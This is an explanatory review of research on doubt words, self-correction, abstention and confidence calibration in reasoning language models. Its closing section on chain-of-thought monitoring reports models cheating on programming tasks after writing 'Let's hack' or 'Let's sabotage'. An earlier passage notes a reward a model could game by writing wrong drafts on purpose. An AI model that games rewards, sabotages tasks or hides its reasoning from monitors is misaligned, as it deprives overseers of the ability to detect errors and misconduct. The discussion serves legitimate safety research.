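The experiment didn't test a neutral remark, such as "Let's continue", for comparison, so some of the benefit could come from any interruption. It also used only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often an interruption turns a right answer into a wrong one. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, correcting 15 percent of the wrong answers adds 4.5 percentage points to accuracy, but making 6.4 percent of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

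d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, applied a similar cue to right and wrong answers alike. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and had successive versions of it answer the MATH-500 problems. Then they queried the model again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Over 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong.

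The cue corrected 23 percent of the wrong answers but made 23 percent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 70 percent accuracy would lose nine points, although a better model would presumably change a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. On cryptic crosswords, the gain was only 0.45 points. The comparison was with the first attempt, not with a second attempt without the cue, so it is unclear how much the wording itself contributed.

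Models can act on a doubt before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave pretrained models their own wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could acknowledge the mistake. Together with the counts above, this suggests that reasoning models differ from ordinary ones more in how often they express doubt than in their ability to respond to it.

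### Blocking the words

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of removing doubt words by making nine of them practically impossible for models to generate. The scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and the 32-billion-parameter version fell by around 10 percent. This drop may understate the value of doubt, because the models sometimes replaced the banned words with synonyms or a paragraph break. It may also overstate that value, because banning common words can disrupt the text in other ways.

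Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, found hardly any loss. Their method, NoWait, blocks a longer list that includes "but", "however" and "again". They ran each benchmark five times:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5% | 73.3 → 71.3% | 66.7 → 68.0% | 16–31% |
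| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0% | 70.0 → 69.3% | 59.3 → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7% | 81.3 → 83.3% | 66.7 → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens counted as wrong, so shorter reasoning may have gained some points by staying under the limit, offsetting points lost from skipping useful checks. Even so, these models clearly didn't need the words expressing doubt.

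The same paper offers training method as an explanation for the conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. The models in the table were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's output. With the words blocked, these smaller models did about as well as Qwen3-32B on the AMC, but lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. The DeepSeek models that Kim and colleagues tested are also distilled. One of them has 32 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't explain the losses.

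Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the text they imitated, which breaks down without its usual connecting words. Models with their own reinforcement learning may be better at checking their work using different words. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B normally works through the same algebra five times, with remarks like "let me check again" in between. With those words blocked, it stops repeating the algebra but still discards a false root and tests its solution in both original equations.

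The method did more harm outside mathematics. On EMMA-mini, an image-reasoning test, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60 percent less and its score fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent. Its scores on three other image benchmarks fell by between 1.8 and 2.5 points.

### Switching ideas too soon

Doubt can also lead a model to abandon a good idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. In the reasoning models they studied, wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as right ones and changed approach about five times as often. That pattern alone doesn't show that switching causes wrong answers, because a model with no workable idea will also switch often.

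They therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the right answer, and reported that more than 70 percent of wrong answers contained at least one such idea. This is weak evidence, because the judges mistook about 18 percent of wrong ideas for right ones in a validation test. If an answer contains six ideas, all wrong, and the judges' mistakes are independent, the judges have about a 70 percent chance of approving at least one.

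The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Their thought-switching penalty, TIP, lowers the score z of words such as "alternatively" early in each new line of reasoning:

$$\hat z = z - \alpha \quad \text{during the first } \beta \text{ tokens of a thought}$$

With the chosen α of 3, the odds of writing such a word fall by a factor of about 20, so a probability of 20 percent becomes 1.2 percent. The chosen β is 600, after which the model may switch freely. The results on the 2024 AIME, from 32 attempts per problem, were:

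| Model | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@16 | Switching words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 → 44.1% | 62.7 → 74.0% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 → 64.1% | 81.7 → 83.0% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 → 74.8% | 89.8 → 89.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words, with no loss of accuracy. Pass@16 didn't fall for any model, so sticking with an idea within one attempt didn't reduce the range of problems the models could solve across attempts. Simply instructing DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea didn't work, and its accuracy fell slightly to 72.4 percent.

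TIP shows that discouraging a change of course can improve reasoning, which gives some support to stability rewards. But its penalty is mild and temporary. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effects can't carry over to other problems as those of training can, and the model can still abandon an idea after pursuing it for a while. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also identifies hasty switching, rather than all switching, as the problem, and finds that hasty switching becomes more frequent as problems get harder.

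### The dispute over "aha moments"

DeepSeek's researchers used the phrase "aha moment" to describe their model stopping to re-evaluate its approach. Reinforcement learning had apparently produced this skill. Skeptics soon disputed both the origin and the usefulness of these moments.

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on 500 mathematics questions. Qwen2.5 models already wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's correct it" before any reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B never did. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports the same habit in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces where "wait" enters a model's training and describes one well-known report of the phrase emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. These papers are probably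 right that the habit predates reinforcement learning, but it can still be useful.

Liu and colleagues found that most reflections by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B occurred in answers that ended up wrong. Some reflections confirmed a right answer or repaired a wrong one. Others repeated themselves without making progress, or replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as when the model changed x = 12 to x = 4. Qwen Pilot (2026) calls replacing a right answer with a wrong one an "Oops Moment" and describes it as prevalent in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning.

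Yet Liu and colleagues describe their training of a small model on Countdown as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection. The model first learned to format its answers and finish in time. From about step 88, it earned more reward by retrying more often, which also produced more empty reflection.

The most negative figures come from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro. They had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in more than a million answers, and it found them in 6.31 percent. Across mathematics, crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57 percent of the answers with a change of strategy and 16.44 percent of those without.

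The puzzle distorts this comparison. The model almost never solved it but changed strategy in 14 percent of attempts, so about 83 percent of all the shifts came from a task on which nothing could have helped. The separate results are more informative:

| Task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Estimated effect on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points (could be chance) |
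| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Almost none |

In mathematics, more than half of the gap disappears when answers to the same problem are compared, because the model changed strategy more often on problems it found hard. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm either. For example, 80 of 100 attempts at a problem might start well and 20 go wrong. The model might change strategy in 2 of the good attempts, without damage, and in 10 of the bad ones, rescuing 4. Attempts with a shift would then be right 50 percent of the time and the others 89 percent, even though the shifts rescued 4 attempts and damaged none.

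The shifts also may not have been entirely spontaneous, because the prompts included a routine for reconsidering. The crossword prompt, for example, included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. The paper's strict definition of an "aha moment" also requires that earlier versions of the model failed at the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and that answers with a shift now beat the average. This definition picks out an ability that appears suddenly during training, so it excludes a model that had always corrected itself.

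Most of these answers came from ordinary models after brief reinforcement learning, the type in which Kim and colleagues found almost no self-correction. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got a similar result, but the model scored only 54 percent on MATH-500 without a shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 92.5 percent for it on the benchmark's hardest level. Something other than reasoning, perhaps a length limit or strict answer matching, must have lowered the first score by many points, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's result is weak evidence about the model's self-correction.

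### Second looks at a finished answer

Kang and colleagues found that over 90 percent of reflections merely confirm the model's first answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Counting each reflection separately makes correction look rarer than it is. A model that corrects its answer once and then confirms it four times has one corrective reflection in five, even though that one determined its final answer. The gain in accuracy from first answer to final answer is a fairer measure. If a model's first answers are wrong 23.5 percent of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means reflection removed about a seventh of its errors.

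Training on text full of reflection also seems to improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kim and colleagues' gains from fine-tuning on hesitant solutions may therefore come less from self-correction than they suppose.

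Reflection can help even less when the model lacks a fact. In *What Makes Reasoning Invalid*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) required models to answer medical questions in four stages, with thinking, a draft, a reflection and a final answer. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matches a throat nerve to the wrong embryonic structure and repeats the error when it reflects, which they call echo reflection. Rereading a false statement about anatomy gives the model no new information, whereas it can expose a mistake in algebra by substituting numbers.

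Their remedy rewards useful reflection during training. It raised the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 62.5 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for GRPO. But a right final answer adds 0.6 to the reward after a wrong draft and only 0.4 after a right one, so a model could increase its reward by writing wrong drafts on purpose. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model got better at catching genuine mistakes.

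### Recovering from planted disruptions

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested what happens when somebody else damages the reasoning. They chose 600 competition problems that all nine of their reasoning models could solve, cut the correct reasoning at five different points, and planted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or unrelated text. The model then continued eight times. Nearly all the models recovered in most cases, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

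The share of sentences expressing doubt rose sharply after the damage from its usual 15 percent or so, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in answers that ended up right. But a different model had written the planted steps, and unfamiliar wording alone can prompt a "wait". In one example, a DeepSeek model doubted a planted step that was correct, then confirmed it. A model may find its own mistakes harder to notice because they are written in its own style.

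Rewriting the reasoning in more assertive language had the opposite effect. The share of doubting sentences fell to 7 percent in the rewritten part and was still only 8 percent in what the model wrote next. Accuracy fell more consistently than under any other intervention, and several models stopped much sooner. This is some of the best evidence that removing doubt from a model's reasoning leads it to express less doubt afterward, since the rewriting hardly changed the meaning of the text. However, the rewriting changed the models' whole style, not just the doubt, and two models wrote several times as much afterward.

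The researchers also added "Wait" directly after each disruption, this time on logic problems. When the disruption was the start of unrelated reasoning, recovery improved by 6.6 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on where the disruption appeared. When it was a wrong step, recovery improved by less than one point, partly because most models already recovered from wrong steps without help.

Whether a model can use its doubt to correct mistakes depends on how capable it is. When QwQ-32B took over damaged reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, there were 97 percent of problems on which it usually reached the right answer. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was only 67 percent.

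### Where the corrections happen

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Ordinary models rarely correct themselves, so studies of them mostly find reflection that corrects nothing. Among reasoning models, distilled models depend more on particular words than models trained directly with reinforcement learning do.

Difficulty explains another part. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, while Kim and colleagues found more doubt words on hard problems, especially in small models. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote "wait" 75 percent more often than the 14-billion-parameter model and "perhaps" more than three times as often. Both findings can hold because Kang and colleagues count only reflection that follows the first candidate answer. On hard problems that answer comes late, so most of the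 doubt comes before it.

Most useful corrections probably also happen before the model reaches its first answer. Both teams tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Kim and colleagues' judge found a successful correction in about 15 percent of its answers, while Kang and colleagues found that reflection after the first answer added at most 3.5 points for any model. The benchmarks differ somewhat, and the second figure subtracts answers that reflection made wrong, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most useful corrections come earlier. If so, training that discouraged only repeated checks of a finished answer would lose few of them. A penalty on every "wait" or every uncertain token also penalizes the earlier doubts, which are most common on the hardest problems.

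## Whether training produces more confident errors

The harm from an uncorrected mistake depends partly on how confident the model appears. A careful user will probably check an answer given with 55 percent confidence, but not one given with 99 percent. Confidence rewards measure confidence by token probabilities and agreement among answers. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and these measures can disagree.

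### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

A reliability curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve follows the diagonal. Both points here lie below it, so this model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point. The distances are 10 and 20 percentage points, which gives an ECE of 0.15.

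The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over all ten answers is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

Another model might also get six of the ten right but state 60 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, the best possible score, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the first model and 0.5, which is chance level, for the second. For someone deciding which answers to check, AUROC may matter more than ECE.

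### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Rewarding only right answers discourages "I don't know" even without an entropy term. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 more on average than abstaining. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight rollouts, two guess right, four guess wrong and two answer "I don't know". The right guesses get an advantage of +1.73 and the other rollouts get −0.58, so the average advantage is +0.19 for guessing and −0.58 for abstaining.

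Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, it is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, so developers who choose between models by benchmark score also favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining. A model can't infer an isolated fact, such as a birthday, from a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

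Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, a model with probability p of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only if p exceeds L/(1+L). To make a model abstain below a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75 percent, this gives a penalty of 3. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

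*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated alongside them. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These models are far larger than those in most of the training experiments. However, the test didn't include versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused the overconfidence.

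The guessing argument also concerns the final answer rather than the reasoning. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over abstaining, but it doesn't reward hiding doubt, because a program that checks only the final number gives full credit for a correct one even if the model writes "this is only a guess" just above it.

### Abstention after reinforcement learning

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics and tested them on questions that have no answer. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four gave that reply less often after training. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 to 8 percent.

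In one of their examples, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem also specifies that the set starts with 1, which makes the erased number 7. With that condition deleted, the trained model assumed the set had 18 numbers and answered 37. This answer fits the remaining conditions, but so does 7. As in the box problem, the algebra never produces a contradiction, so only doubt about the assumption could have kept the model from giving its answer.

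Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The same model now refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy stayed at 72 percent on MATH-500, but was 85 instead of 90 percent on GSM8K and 50 instead of 57 percent on the AMC. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention. The model also refused 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues didn't test any answerable ones, so it may have learned to refuse questions outside mathematics whether or not they were answerable.

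Other researchers reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving different rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers reduced hallucination rates by 19.1 percent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to follow a refusal with a clarification, and reports no drop in performance on answerable questions.

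It is harder to establish whether a model learns to abstain on the right questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training with Kalai and colleagues' scoring at penalties above and below a critical value. With penalties below that value, the model abstained on 1 to 3 percent of new problems, compared with 2 percent before training. It still answered most of the problems where its chance of success had been below the threshold, although the formula, applied to each problem separately, would have it abstain on all of them. At four times the critical value, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

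Training thus seems to have changed the model's general willingness to answer more than its judgment of particular problems. Just above the critical value, the model did discriminate somewhat, abstaining on 11 percent of the problems it had found harder and 1 percent of the rest. The best policy also shifts during training because accuracy changes. In one run with a threshold of 75 percent, the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps, and from then on answering gave a higher average reward than abstaining.

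### Confidence before and after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty and rewarded the model only for correct answers. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence. Its ECE had fallen from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but had risen from 0.40 to 0.46 on average across six other datasets.

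The model's accuracy explains this difference. It answered 63.0 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 53.9 percent of the others. A model that always stated 100 percent confidence would have an ECE of 0.37 on the first and 0.46 on the second, the values Damani and colleagues measured. The AUROC was 0.50 on both, so the stated confidence had become useless for finding errors. It had been nearly useless before training too, with an AUROC of 0.54. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence before training was roughly 93 percent.

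The model made fewer confident errors on the task it was trained on because it made fewer errors there. It was wrong about as often as before on the other tasks, but now with full confidence. However, ordinary training did not require the model to give a confidence figure, so it had no practice in doing so.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured both token-based and stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, using GRPO. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

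| Measure | Token-based confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence only | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

They conclude that training made the model more overconfident, but that conclusion rests on the token-based figure in the second row. The other three calibration errors fell as accuracy rose. The printed formula counts only part of the ECE as overconfidence, so the overconfidence measure can't exceed the ECE. They presumably averaged over the overconfident answers alone instead.

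Average token-based confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.88 to 0.98 during training, but this rise is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the whole response, which would be close to zero for a response of hundreds of tokens, so the reported figures must be averages per token. Like token entropy, they therefore reflect certainty about the next token rather than about the answer.

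The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it appears in both columns and higher accuracy can't explain it. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that GRPO-style training makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's alternative training method avoids this decline in two small Qwen mathematics models while matching or exceeding GRPO's accuracy.

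None of these runs used an uncertainty penalty. A confidence reward can strengthen wrong majority answers and eventually lower accuracy, so it would probably produce more confident errors than training on right answers does. The effect of an entropy penalty that applies only to correct answers is harder to predict, because the answer key still limits which answers training reinforces.

### Why reasoning models can be better calibrated

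*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This is surprising because most reasoning models have had the most training of this kind, directly or through the model they imitate, and so would seem likely to be the most overconfident. The count of 33 is uncertain because the printed results for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

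Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its ordinary counterpart were both right about 72 percent of the time, but the reasoning model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.042 compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues also interrupted models partway through their reasoning. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the text went on, while the ordinary models' calibration showed no consistent improvement.

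To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove either expressions of doubt or detours from the DeepSeek model's chains of thought. The DeepSeek model then read the edited text and stated its confidence. The researchers also tried removing the model's explicit assessment of its own confidence, and removing the reasoning altogether. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

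| Removed from the reasoning | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| Assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| Expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
| All reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised the expected calibration error (ECE) about as much as removing all the reasoning, though accuracy hardly changed. Without the expressions of doubt, the model became overconfident but better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated a confidence of 95 or 65 percent, and its answers at 95 percent were generally right. The expressions of doubt thus affected the model's overall confidence more than its ability to tell good answers from bad.

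The gain doesn't require reinforcement learning. When Yoon and colleagues showed three non-reasoning models three examples of exploratory reasoning, calibration improved in all of them. The expected calibration error of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration, so longer text alone is not enough.

These results fit the damage that Damani and colleagues found, because their model wrote only about 92 tokens per HotpotQA answer and had little room to explore. Training on right answers may raise the model's confidence, while long exploration may uncover evidence that lowers it. If so, an uncertainty penalty that shortened exploration would also harm calibration.

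But removing failed attempts from a finished text is not the same as training a model to reason differently. The edited argument looks stronger than the work behind it, so some increase in the model's confidence was reasonable. A model that always reasoned without backtracking could learn how often such reasoning is right, provided that training gave it feedback on its confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

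Damani and colleagues provided this feedback with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

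If a model is right with probability p and states confidence q, the derivative of its expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p. A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60 percent confidence, but 0.20 if it states 100 percent.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward simplifies to p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence incurs no penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another standard rule, would bring the problem back, because an answer with an honest confidence of 60 percent would earn −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

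In training, the reward worked much as the theory predicts:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The AUROC on HotpotQA also rose, to 0.69, so the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy every time. In a separate run on mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, at nearly the same accuracy. Calibration carried over only partly to other tasks, where the ECE of 0.21 was still poor.

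Ma and colleagues found that RLCR could reduce accuracy. It scored 32.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0 for GRPO, a difference of about two problems. It also did worse on the 2025 AIME but better on three easier benchmarks, so its average was only 0.9 points lower.

They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more probable also raises average confidence. However, their proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving the effect on calibration. If right answers average 95 percent confidence and wrong ones 90 percent, shifting one percentage point of probability from wrong to right answers raises average confidence by 0.05 points and accuracy by a full point, so the model becomes less overconfident.

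Their method, DCPO, is useful whether or not the proof holds. It trains the reasoning only on correctness and the confidence figure only on calibration. The target for the confidence figure blends the answer's own correctness with the accuracy of the whole group. DCPO averaged 60.8 percent accuracy on the five benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 for RLCR.

Later work has continued to pursue accuracy and calibration together. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that scoring a model's stated confidence makes training noisier, because the model samples that number like any other text. Its method, CREDO, instead computes confidence with a deterministic readout, and achieved the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's comparisons on mathematics and programming. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains on the gap between predicted and actual success,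 and reports gains in performance and calibration on single questions and a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

### Calibration without correction

A final confidence score can be well calibrated without any change to the reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether answers from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were right. On HotpotQA, the second model's predictions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, even though the first model's reasoning was unchanged and its own stated confidence was useless. On other tasks, the second model's ECE was 0.24.

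Good calibration also doesn't require much written doubt. When the RLCR model was told to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its output on HotpotQA fell from 249 to 113 tokens, which leaves little room for backtracking, yet its ECE rose only to 0.09. On the other datasets, its ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the analysis helped somewhat. When the model from ordinary training was told to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

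A model can also correct itself often and still be overconfident. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which often corrected itself in Kim and colleagues' mathematics tests, answered 49 percent of NonambigQA questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.195. Yoon and colleagues note that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 55 percent.

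## What people checking the reasoning can still see

A calibrated confidence score helps a user decide how far to trust an answer, but to find a faulty step, the user usually has to read the chain of thought. People and monitoring programs also read it to find out what a model intends to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) covers both uses, listing mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect.

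Written doubt matters more for catching mistakes than for catching misbehavior. In a wrong solution to the box problem, the algebra is sound, so a remark like "wait, should this be the longest diagonal?" might be a reader's only hint. A model's reasoning may express no doubt before it cheats on a programming task, so a reader would look for the plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that misbehaving models often write remarks such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Hesitation over whether an action is allowed could also be a clue, but it is one of many.

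### Doubt as a clue to mistakes

How much a reviewer loses when doubt disappears depends on which answers it disappears from. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 30. The reviewer starts with the answers that express doubt and picks the rest at random. With invented numbers, training could have these effects:

| Effect of training | Wrong answers with doubt | Right answers with doubt | Mistakes found, on average |
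|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 12 |
| Removes doubt from half the answers of each kind | 6 of 20 | 9 of 80 | 8.5 |
| Removes doubt mostly from right answers | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 13.3 |
| Removes all doubt | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 6 |

In the third row, the reviewer is better off than before, although the model expresses doubt in only 16 answers instead of 30. Counts of doubt words before and after training therefore can't show how much a reviewer has lost unless they are separate for right and wrong answers.

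Doubt did not consistently point to errors in tests on finished models. Most of the unprompted doubts that Kim and colleagues checked were false alarms. In the study of underthinking by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a reviewer could have found many mistakes by starting with the answers that changed approach most often, but also by starting with the longest answers. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, doubt was slightly more common in right answers than in wrong ones, presumably because noticing the planted damage helped the model recover.

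The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues comes closest to testing how a reader responds to confident wording. With the expressions of doubt removed, the model reading the text became overconfident but better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the same model had written the reasoning, and people may respond differently. A direct test would give people the same solutions with and without the doubts and count how many wrong answers they accept in each case. It should also include solutions from a model trained with an uncertainty penalty, because edited text can have gaps where the doubts used to be.

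### The case for keeping the reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning because it gives them a rare view of what a model is doing. They say a model might reveal its reasoning in text because it needs to write things down to solve the problem, or because it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to.

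Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, have to write out intermediate results in any long enough calculation. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text because models learn to use language much as people do.

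This argument applies more strongly to the steps of a calculation than to doubts about them. A model working on the box problem may have to write down the two squared diagonals before it can compare them, but it can switch to the longer one without writing "I think I made a critical mistake." Most expressions of doubt probably depend on the model's tendency to think out loud, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust than the need to do so. Doubt that starts a correction is an intermediate case, since the words can influence what the model writes next.

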